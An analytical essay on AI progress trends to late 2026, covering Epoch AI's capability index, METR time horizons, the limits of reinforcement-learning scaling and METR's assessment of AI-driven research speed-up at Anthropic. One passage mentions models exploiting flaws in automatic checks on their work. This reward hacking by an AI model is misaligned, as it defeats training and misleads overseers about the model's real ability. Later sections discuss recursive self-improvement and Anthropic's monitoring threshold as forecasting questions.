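The first big release of 2026 did not clearly change the pace. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend for the 50% horizon but well within its error bars. METR can't follow the trend much further with its present tasks, because it calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Its published series stopped in May 2026 with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's September analysis extends the evidence only to June. When it collected its data on 1 September, no model released after Claude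 Fable 5 had set a new ECI record. Such a gap is not unusual, since o1 had held the record for more than three months.

### Did reasoning training cause the speed-up?

The dates fit poorly with the view that reasoning models caused the speedup. In Epoch AI's first analysis, the trend steepened five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. The steeper segment began with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, none of which is a reasoning model. Even the latest date in the 90% range, 19 August 2024, is more than three weeks before o1-preview's release.

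One of these models seems to have had the wrong date. The data for the first analysis include only one Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a score of 132.3 and a date of 24 May 2024. Epoch AI now lists two versions, one from May with 127.2 points and one from September with 132.7. The first analysis appears to have paired the later version's score with a date close to the earlier version's. With this point removed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet becomes the record-holder of June 2024, and the best-fitting bend moves to 13 May, still four months before o1-preview.

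A better reply is that the method forced the two segments to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope, a connected line can't reproduce the jump and has to start climbing early to reach the higher level in time. Epoch AI's two separate lines from September 2026 suggest how early. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the slower line stood at 132.6 and the steeper one at 137.3. Extended backwards, the steeper line meets the slower one in early February 2024. A bend in spring 2024 is therefore compatible with a change that came only that September.

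METR's data also support a later date. When Epoch AI fitted a bent line to METR's original series, it found a speed-up of 40% in October 2024, a month after o1-preview. In that series, the horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4 to 30 minutes for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, doubling every eight months. Over the following 13 months it rose to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every four months. But the first reasoning model, o1-preview, did not bring a jump, at least in this series. Its horizon of 22 minutes was shorter than that of the October Claude model, which Epoch AI counts as a model without reasoning training.

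A more serious difficulty for this view is that models without reasoning training had also begun to improve at close to the faster rate. According to Epoch AI's September figures, the record ECI score among these models rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, reaching 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the next twelve months it rose by 11.1 points, to 137.6 with GPT-4.5, an acceleration hidden by the average of 6 points a year.

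Part of the contrast may come from poor measurement of GPT-4, whose score has a 90% range of 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score was near the bottom of that range, the first year's progress was about 5 points, and the change in 2024 was smaller than it appears. Developers may also have already been using more reinforcement learning in ordinary models, or training them on solutions written by reasoning models. Epoch AI warns that its division into two kinds of model is not clean. Heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written chains of thought all arrived within a few months of one another. If reinforcement learning caused most of the speedup, an early start in spring 2024 does little to weaken this view. If better training text caused most of it, the faster rate would still be real, but reasoning training would not be its main cause.

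Comparing closely related models gives cleaner evidence than comparing dates. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3 and released the two less than a month apart. R1 has an ECI of 139.7 and V3 has one of 133.1, and their 90% ranges don't overlap. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model, and the one that reasons at length scored 5.7 points higher than the one that doesn't. Google's experimental reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash gained only about 1 point over the standard model, though both scores have wide ranges.

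These pairs don't separate the effect of training from that of inference compute, because the reasoning versions also write much longer answers. The first two suggest that adding reasoning can raise scores by about 6 points at once, or roughly a year of progress at the slower rate, which strongly supports a jump. But a developer can add reasoning to a model only once, so this gain doesn't explain why the frontier then kept rising by 14 points a year instead of 6. Sustaining the extra 8 points a year requires more than one further 6-point gain every year, from larger-scale reinforcement learning or some other repeatable improvement.

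## The view that the gains from reasoning training will slow

People who expect a slowdown doubt that developers can keep improving models at this rate by adding more reinforcement learning, the obvious way to try. They argue that developers could expand this stage of training so quickly only because it started so small, and that once it costs about as much as the rest of training, it can grow no faster than the companies' computing budgets. They also argue that further gains require enormous increases in computation and that the results so far fit a curve that flattens.

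### How long reinforcement learning could outgrow the budget

OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much computation for reasoning training as o1, which came out about four months earlier. In May 2025 Epoch AI, in *How far can reasoning models scale?*, tried to estimate how long such growth could last. Most developers kept their figures secret, so it started from an estimate for DeepSeek's R1, which had similar benchmark scores to o1. R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and cost about $1 million, around a fifth as much as pre-training the base model on text. The industry's largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 170 times as much as R1's reinforcement learning.

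Reasoning training that grows tenfold every four months grows a thousandfold a year. Total training computation was growing about fourfold a year, so the gap between them would shrink by a factor of 250 a year, and a 170-fold gap would close in about 11 months. If o3 had already used ten times as much reasoning training as R1, the gap would close in six months. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reinforcement learning of R1's sister model, R1-Zero, at 3.75% of its pre-training, a lower starting point that would stretch the time to about 15 months. Epoch AI concluded that the growth of reasoning training could slow to the general fourfold rate "perhaps within a year", and that progress might slow after that.

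The next table shows why the early increases were so cheap. It counts the computation for pre-training as 1.

| Tenfold increase in reinforcement learning | Total training computation | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2 times |

Between the first two rows, reinforcement learning increases a hundredfold while the total cost about doubles. Another hundredfold increase multiplies the total by about 50. If every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds the same number of points to a score, slowing from thousandfold to fourfold growth a year would cut the yearly gain from extra reinforcement learning by four-fifths, from three of those steps to 0.6 of one.

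Some developers seem to have already made the easy increases in computation for reinforcement learning. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting it had used as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, disclosed using more computation for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the base model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't published comparable figures, so these two cases don't establish whether the same is true of them.

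Developers could run short of suitable training problems before they run short of computing power. As models improve, more of their training problems become too easy, and Epoch AI warned that developers might struggle to find or write enough hard and varied replacements. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) raises the related question of whether models' tendency to exploit flaws in the automatic checks on their work will make new training tasks much slower to build.

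### What more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri and colleagues studied these returns with more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip). In most of them they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. They kept 1,000 problems out of training, and at every hundredth training step they had the model write 16 solutions to each. The share of correct solutions is the pass rate, R. They found that it followed an S-shaped curve:

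R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the computation spent so far, R₀ the pass rate at the start and A the ceiling. M is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Their longest run on this model lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half, excluding the first 1,500 hours, closely predicted the second half. The fitted ceiling was 64.5%, so more than a third of the model's attempts would still fail however long the training went on. B was 1.7, which means the model goes from a tenth of its total gain to nine-tenths while computation rises about 13-fold. Doubling computation again adds two-thirds of the remaining gain, and further training adds almost nothing.

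This is the best experimental evidence for the slowdown view, because the curve flattened far below 100%, so the test's maximum score can't explain the flattening. But the formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, and Khatri and colleagues found several ways to raise the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one version of the method, and longer answers and larger batches of problems also raised it. A much bigger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the small one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. Developers can change all of these between releases, so a series of frontier models may keep improving even if each training run reaches a ceiling.

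In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord used OpenAI's launch charts to estimate how its models improve with more inference compute and more reinforcement learning. On a competition mathematics exam, 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart covering o1 and o3 is fairly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

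Ord found the same ratio when he compared models at different answer lengths. o3 matched o1 with about a third as many tokens (words or pieces of words), and GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3. If each model had ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one before, which OpenAI has confirmed only for o3, a tenfold increase in this training improved performance about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

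Reinforcement learning is inefficient because it gives a model so little feedback. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer passed. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as pre-training.

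Ord then estimated how much more reinforcement learning compute would match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which used to take about 100 times more pre-training. Other researchers had previously suggested that 1,000 times more inference compute gives a similar gain. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so Ord arrived at a millionfold increase. He thought developers had already achieved roughly that since the first reasoning models, while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would cost about a million times as much. He therefore expected "another jump or two" beyond GPT-5, and then no more cheap gains from reinforcement learning.

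*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, does not present returning to pre-training as promising either. It notes that developers scaled up pre-training a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. They scaled it up another tenfold for GPT-4.5, but OpenAI soon retired that model.

The millionfold figure multiplies several rough estimates together, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The 10,000-fold figure has better support but comes from a few points on one company's charts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computation axis. Ord had found a version with relative numbers, which answers part of the objection. Epoch AI argues more persuasively that better methods can make the line steeper. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best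 recipe had more than twice the slope of a common older one. If OpenAI doubled its slope, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to a hundredfold, matching the increase for inference. But those experiments were much smaller than o3's training, so they can't show how much OpenAI has improved.

OpenAI's straight lines are compatible with Khatri and colleagues' S-curve, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight when computation is plotted on a logarithmic scale. A developer whose results follow a straight line may therefore be far from a ceiling or quite near one. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derived both shapes as approximations to the same simplified training process. They also found that how reliably the fitted curves predicted later training varied with the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test.

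### Whether longer answers remain expensive

Ord thinks most of the benefit of reasoning training comes from longer answers. In one comparison of two Claude models, the reasoning model scored only slightly higher than the ordinary one with answers of the same length, but it could make good use of answers about 30 times as long. A company pays for training once but pays for long answers every time someone uses the model. If progress depends on ever longer answers, cost will eventually limit it.

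Epoch AI replied that this burden doesn't last, because reaching a given level of ability soon becomes cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At a tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

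Falling prices answer the worry that abilities will stay expensive, but the newest ability can still cost more than ever. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell very fast, yet much of the progress in top scores had required more expensive models. Epoch AI adds that its trend may overstate the ability of small models, which often do better on benchmarks than in other work.

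Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons why AI models might cost more to run, only one of which suggests that gains will slow. Suppose an AI model does a task for $5 that a person would do for $100. If a later model does a $1,000 task for $50, its bill is ten times as high, but it is still 95% cheaper than the person. Such progress can continue for as long as models can handle bigger tasks. But if the later model spends $50 on the original $100 task, it has used up much of its cost advantage and can't make many more gains of that kind. The writer suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but illustrates the argument with invented data. Settling the question would require measuring how AI costs have changed as a share of human costs on the same tasks.

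Even if bigger tasks are worth the money, there may not be enough chips to run them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts higher prices for the best models and a shortage, especially for long jobs in which a model works through many steps with tools. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for such jobs grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026. If the length of the longest tasks models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. Without efficiency gains, the available chips could then run only a little over half as many of these tasks at once as a year earlier. So far, such gains have been large enough to offset this.

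### An S-curve for METR's time horizons

The evidence so far concerns what goes into training. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, looked for a slowdown in the results. They took METR's original time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted the curve

h = γσ(δ₁t + δ₂),

where h is the horizon, t is the release date and σ is the logistic function from the ability formula. The horizon can never exceed γ. At the curve's turning point it stops steepening and begins to flatten, and there the horizon is exactly half of γ. Ge and colleagues dated the turning point to 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

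They also fitted a second curve that separates base models from reasoning:

h = γ₁b(t)(1 + γ₂r(t)).

Here b and r are separate S-curves for base ability and reasoning ability, and r is zero for models without reasoning training. The two are multiplied because reasoning is of little use without a good base model. In this version, the turning point was 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stayed close to METR's long-run exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off.

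Ge and colleagues also proved that a series of well-spaced S-curves, multiplied together, can keep growing rapidly until the last one starts to level off. On this view, AI progress will stop without another breakthrough as important as reasoning. The general idea is hard to refute because its supporters can attribute any continued growth to a new breakthrough, but the specific predicted dates are much easier to test.

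The single S-curve fitted the 15 horizons better than METR's exponential, with a typical error of about 5 minutes compared with 18. The comparison is biased towards the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted their curve by minimising squared errors in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. In squared minutes, a 10% error on a two-hour horizon counts 576 times as much as a 10% error on GPT-4's five-minute horizon, so the last few models largely determined the shape of the S-curve.

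The more basic difficulty, which METR has also pointed out, is that an S-curve looks like an exponential early on. The next table shows the horizons from three models of progress that start on the same exponential path but have ceilings of 10, 20 and 1,000 hours.

| If the exponential had reached | 10-hour ceiling | 20-hour ceiling | 1,000-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 55 minutes | 57 minutes | 60 minutes |
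| 5 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes | 4 hours | 4 hours 59 minutes |
| 20 hours | 6 hours 40 minutes | 10 hours | 19 hours 36 minutes |

In the first row the horizons differ by only five minutes, even though one ceiling is 100 times as high as another. In the second row they differ by more, but still by much less than METR's uncertainty about a single model such as Claude Opus 4.5. Doubling the ceiling and making the turning point one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged. This explains how METR could place the turning point far in the future while Ge and colleagues, fitting an S-curve to much the same data, placed it in the past.

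Khatri and colleagues' results show that the choice of formula matters a lot even when the flattening is visible. When they fitted a power law, another common type of curve, to their long run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it implied a ceiling of 100%, but starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered that to 74%. Their S-curve gave 64.5% both times, and the run levelled off near 65%. They could check which curve was right because one training run reaches its ceiling within weeks, but forecasts of AI progress as a whole can't be checked this way in advance.

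### What had happened by late 2026

| Prediction | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2025: growth in reasoning training could slow within about a year | xAI and Cursor seem to have reached or passed the level of pre-training, but the largest developers have not published figures | Plausible but unconfirmed |
| Epoch AI, May 2025: progress may slow after that | The ECI kept rising at its post-2024 rate | Late |
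| Ord, November 2025: one or two more jumps from cheap reinforcement learning | The ECI frontier rose 17 points above GPT-5 by September 2026 | Not yet due for reinforcement learning; too low as a forecast of all progress |
| Ge and colleagues, February 2026: a single S-curve turned in June 2025 | Horizons rose far above its ceiling | Refuted |
| Ge and colleagues, February 2026: reasoning gains turn in June 2026 | Horizons were already above the forecast; METR's tasks can't measure what came next | Forecast levels refuted, flattening untested |

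The single S-curve's ceiling was far too low. It is twice the horizon the curve gives for June 2025. GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of a little over two hours on the original tasks, so the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was well above that whether or not METR's public tasks are included, and METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

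The two-part curve did somewhat better. Its forecast for early July 2026 should have been close to the seven and a half hours given by extending METR's long-run trend from GPT-5. Opus 4.6 had already passed that in February, with a horizon of 12 hours. The enlarged task set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) may explain part of the difference, but reducing Opus 4.6's estimate by the same factor by which the new tasks raised GPT-5's still leaves nearly eight hours. After its turning point in June, the reasoning part of the curve could at most double the horizon again, to about 15 hours. Mythos Preview was already at that level, so the curve could fit only if base models still had a good deal to add. An S-curve with a higher ceiling and a later turning point could fit all these results, so the failure of these two curves doesn't rule out a plateau.

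Ord's prediction is harder to judge because he was writing about one source of progress. The step from o3 to GPT-5, which he thinks involved ten times more reinforcement learning, added about 3 ECI points. Two more steps of that size would add 6 points, about a third of the rise that followed. Either reinforcement learning became much more efficient, as Epoch AI suspected, or most of the rise came from other sources, such as better base models or longer answers. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026), Kourabi and Patel still attributed major gains to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning. Ord could also be right about the cost of reinforcement learning and wrong about how much other improvements would compensate for it.

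The slowdown predicted by the compute argument has not arrived on schedule. A year after Epoch AI's analysis, the ECI frontier was rising as fast as before, and by November 2026 two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top of the index. One explanation is that the largest developers started from a lower level of reinforcement learning compute than Epoch AI assumed and could still increase it easily in 2026. Ord himself thought in late 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached the point where reinforcement learning matched pre-training. In that case, the slowdown is only delayed. The other explanation is that growth in reinforcement learning did slow but mattered less than the attention it received suggested, in which case a slowdown may not come at all. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without figures from the developers.

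Computing budgets still limit how fast reasoning training can grow. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch had expected the growth of reasoning training to slow to close to that rate. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Two more years of fourfold growth would raise its annual spending from about $40 billion to about $640 billion.

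A slowdown should be visible in the ECI within about a year of starting. GPT-6 Astra reached about 167 in September 2026. If the frontier had returned to 6 points a year after that, it would stand near 173 in September 2027, compared with about 181 at 14 points a year. That 8-point difference is larger than the uncertainty in most recent models' scores, though six months would be too short to tell the two rates apart.

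## The view that progress is speeding up again because AI helps to build AI

AI companies use their own models to write code, set up experiments and analyse the results. If this speeds up research, the next model arrives sooner and can do more of the work on the one after it. Some people think this has already made progress faster than it was in 2024 and 2025, and that it could speed up further. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. Anthropic says its models can't do this yet.

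The evidence for this view comes mostly from inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. But the volume of code is a poor measure of research, because AI can write a lot of code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. A better test is whether Anthropic's models are improving faster, which METR has tried to measure from the company's internal records.

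### What METR examined

METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on pre-training, reinforcement learning and training compute, staff numbers, and internal surveys, and they held about 15 interviews. They did not test the unreleased models themselves (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), so they relied on Anthropic's own scores.

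Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to tasks with clear instructions and results that can be graded. The team was very unsure of it and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from its report of about 100 pages, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than METR would like. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also disclosed that one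 team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. These precautions against bias are reasonable, but they don't make up for the missing evidence.

### Comparing the earlier and later rates

The main published result uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI based on a different set of benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

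A simplified example shows what can change such a ratio. Suppose a company's best model scored 130 in March 2024, 150 in October 2025 and 174 in October 2026. The top score rose 20 points in the first 19 months, or 12.6 a year, and then 24 points in the next 12 months, which is 1.9 times as fast. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Earlier rate (points a year) | Later rate (points a year) | Ratio |
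|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 24 | 1.9 |
| The March 2024 score should have been 127 | 14.5 | 24 | 1.7 |
| The October 2025 score should have been 153 | 14.5 | 21 | 1.4 |
| The baseline starts in October 2024, with a score of 133 | 17 | 24 | 1.4 |
| The data end in June 2026, with a score of 164 | 12.6 | 21 | 1.7 |

An error in the October 2025 score distorts the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one the most, because a score that is too low makes the earlier rate too low and the later rate too high. An estimate that uses many models is less sensitive to any one of them, but a slow stretch before the break would still inflate the ratio. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

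The last row resembles what happened when METR added newer data. Anthropic had estimated a ratio of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical report published with the model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026.

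These models also help to distinguish a faster rate from a single jump. If the company in the example had gained 11 points from one exceptional model and otherwise kept to its old rate, it would have ended the year with almost the same score, but it would then gain about 13 points the next year instead of 24. Claude Mythos Preview could have been such a jump. In May 2026, Todd noted that it made about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index, but he thought this might be a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run. Mowshowitz observes that the scores of public models are still consistent with a single jump, while those of unreleased models continue to rise at the faster rate.

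The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. As with the ECI, the size of the speed-up depends on the choice of scale, and an estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no speed-up.

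### Why the public frontier still looks straight

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Public data show even less of a change, since Epoch AI's index has kept rising by about 14 points a year. The next table starts from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 and shows what the record score would have been if the rate had changed that October.

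| Rate since October 2025 | Record in June 2026 | Record in early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year (no change) | 162 | 165 |
| 20 points a year (1.4 times) | 166 | 170 |
| 27 points a year (1.9 times) | 170 | 177 |
| Actual record | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | About 167 (GPT-6 Astra) |

The public frontier clearly did not start advancing twice as fast in October 2025. A 1.4-fold speed-up is harder to rule out, because the individual scores are uncertain by about 3 points either way.

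METR and Epoch AI can both be right, because a company that is catching up improves faster than the frontier. If Anthropic began a year 5 points behind the frontier and ended it level, it would gain 19 points while the frontier gained 14. Anthropic's gain would be almost 1.6 times an earlier rate of 12 points a year, even if the frontier's pace had not changed. Todd noted in May that Anthropic had previously lagged on the ECI, so catching up probably explains some of the difference.

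The two indices also measure somewhat different abilities. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's contains more programming and long tasks with tools, while progress at the top of Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics. Epoch AI can also include a model only after its release, and its last full analysis used data up to 1 September, before the public knew about Model 3 and Model 4. If the speed-up is real and general, the public frontier should rise above its earlier trend as companies release models of that generation. Anthropic's rate of progress should fall back towards that of other companies if it was mainly catching up, because it is now at the front.

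### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Even a real doubling could have causes other than AI. The most obvious is computation, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change in slope. Anthropic does use more compute every year, but it also did so before October 2025. METR's conclusion is strong evidence against Todd's suggestion of an unusually large training run, at least as an explanation for the whole year.

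METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. The rate of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9, and 80% of that increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain, and the public version omits most of the reasoning behind it.

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez summarises part of the argument, which is that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. This is convincing for a single breakthrough but less so for hiring, because new staff stay and keep contributing, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR had data on staff numbers and may have dealt with this objection in the part that Anthropic removed.

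METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025 and that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up a year later. If Anthropic's rate was steady throughout that year, the other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew, which would be quite a coincidence. A simpler possibility is that the rate rose during the year and 1.9 is an average. METR lists signs of a recent further rise in some growth rates as one reason its estimate may be too low.

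### What researchers say about their own productivity

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than the benchmark scores show. In February 2026, the typical researcher in a survey said Claude Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity. The average answer for Mythos Preview was about a fourfold gain. By October, respondents to informal Slack polls put the gain from the best internal model at about twelvefold.

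METR has long distrusted such answers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions coarse. Earlier METR research found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI was helping them. In its November assessment, METR treated the twelvefold figure as very weak evidence.

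Even an accurate answer about researchers' productivity would not give the rate of progress, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for chips to run it, and the experiment may fail. Todd estimated in May that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times, which is equivalent to raising the productivity gain to the power of 0.39. By the same conversion, a fourfold gain in productivity would make progress 1.7 times as fast, and a twelvefold gain 2.6 times as fast.

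METR's estimate of AI's contribution is therefore what we would expect if Anthropic's researchers were really about four times as productive and overestimated their gains by a factor of three. That is believable, given how much engineers have overestimated their gains before. But the conversion from productivity to AI's contribution depends on one rough estimate, and it could fail for large gains if many more experiments have to compete for the same chips.

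Todd accepted the 1.6-fold figure in May, partly because Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had estimated it, and concluded that AI could not yet be causing a large speed-up. Mowshowitz adds that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If METR is right about AI's share, those estimates were too low by the autumn, although they may have been accurate in the spring.

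### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring once AI dramatically speeds up its research. Ajeya Cotra describes the two conditions for this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic must see or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI automating that research rather than from more computation or other inputs.

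In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but estimated that it was less than twofold. The company was less certain in the private version. Brinsa reports that its central estimate there was just below two, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

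Some of this disagreement arises because the two sides measure different things. METR's main estimate is of the total speed-up, including causes other than AI, and its guess about AI's share implies less than a doubling from AI alone. METR also compares recent progress with a 19-month average, while Anthropic's threshold uses the fastest sustained rate of the earlier period. If METR's average includes slow months, Anthropic's baseline would give a lower ratio. But Anthropic's threshold requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling.

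Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In the filing for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" it. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too imprecise to show which of them is right. The difference between 1.9 and 2.1 matters little for forecasting, but Anthropic's obligations depend on it.

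Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions and promised a report "in the coming weeks" with the company's analysis and its position on the threshold. It is unclear whether Anthropic has published the report. On 24 November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) listed a TechCrunch headline about Anthropic warning that it was very close to recursive self-improvement, but the headline could refer to the stock-market filing rather than the report.

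### When a speed-up feeds itself

AI could double the speed of research once and then have little further effect. Progress will keep getting faster only if each new generation of models speeds up research by more than enough to offset the extra research needed to build the next one.

Suppose every 10 points of ability makes research 1.5 times as fast, but each further 10 points takes 1.3 times as much research as the last. Each step then takes 1.3/1.5, or about 87%, as long as the one before. If the first takes eight months, the next three take about 6.9, 6.0 and 5.2 months. If each further 10 points instead takes 1.6 times as much research, every step takes about 7% longer than the last, so progress slows even though AI keeps making researchers faster. Progress therefore speeds up only if AI's boost to research speed is larger than the growth in the research needed, and METR's finding that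 progress has doubled is mainly evidence about the boost.

People also limit the speed-up as long as they remain part of the process. If they must do a third of the work at their old speed, research can go at most three times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. METR found that Anthropic was using AI mainly as an assistant, and that the AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. But researchers described "signs of life", which suggests this limit could loosen soon.

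METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months. This is some evidence against predictions of a slowdown based on training costs. However, METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it has little confidence in its current view.

Forecasts that assume compounding gains give very short timelines. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, within a year. Todd, whose extrapolation Mowshowitz quotes, expects Claude to lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and to have almost fully automated it by the end of that year. These dates depend on the recent speedup continuing in the same way. One year of faster progress is weak support for that assumption, especially since the size of the speedup is uncertain and its cause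 is partly hidden.

### Graded tasks and everyday research

The loop also requires AI to improve at research itself, much of which is hard to grade, whereas AECI tasks have answers that a program or a language model can mark. Chan and Huamani of the Associated Press report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the speed-up may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define.

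In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that AI is far weaker at the work of building AI than benchmarks imply. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of the real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's time horizons would predict, and much more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid self-improvement.

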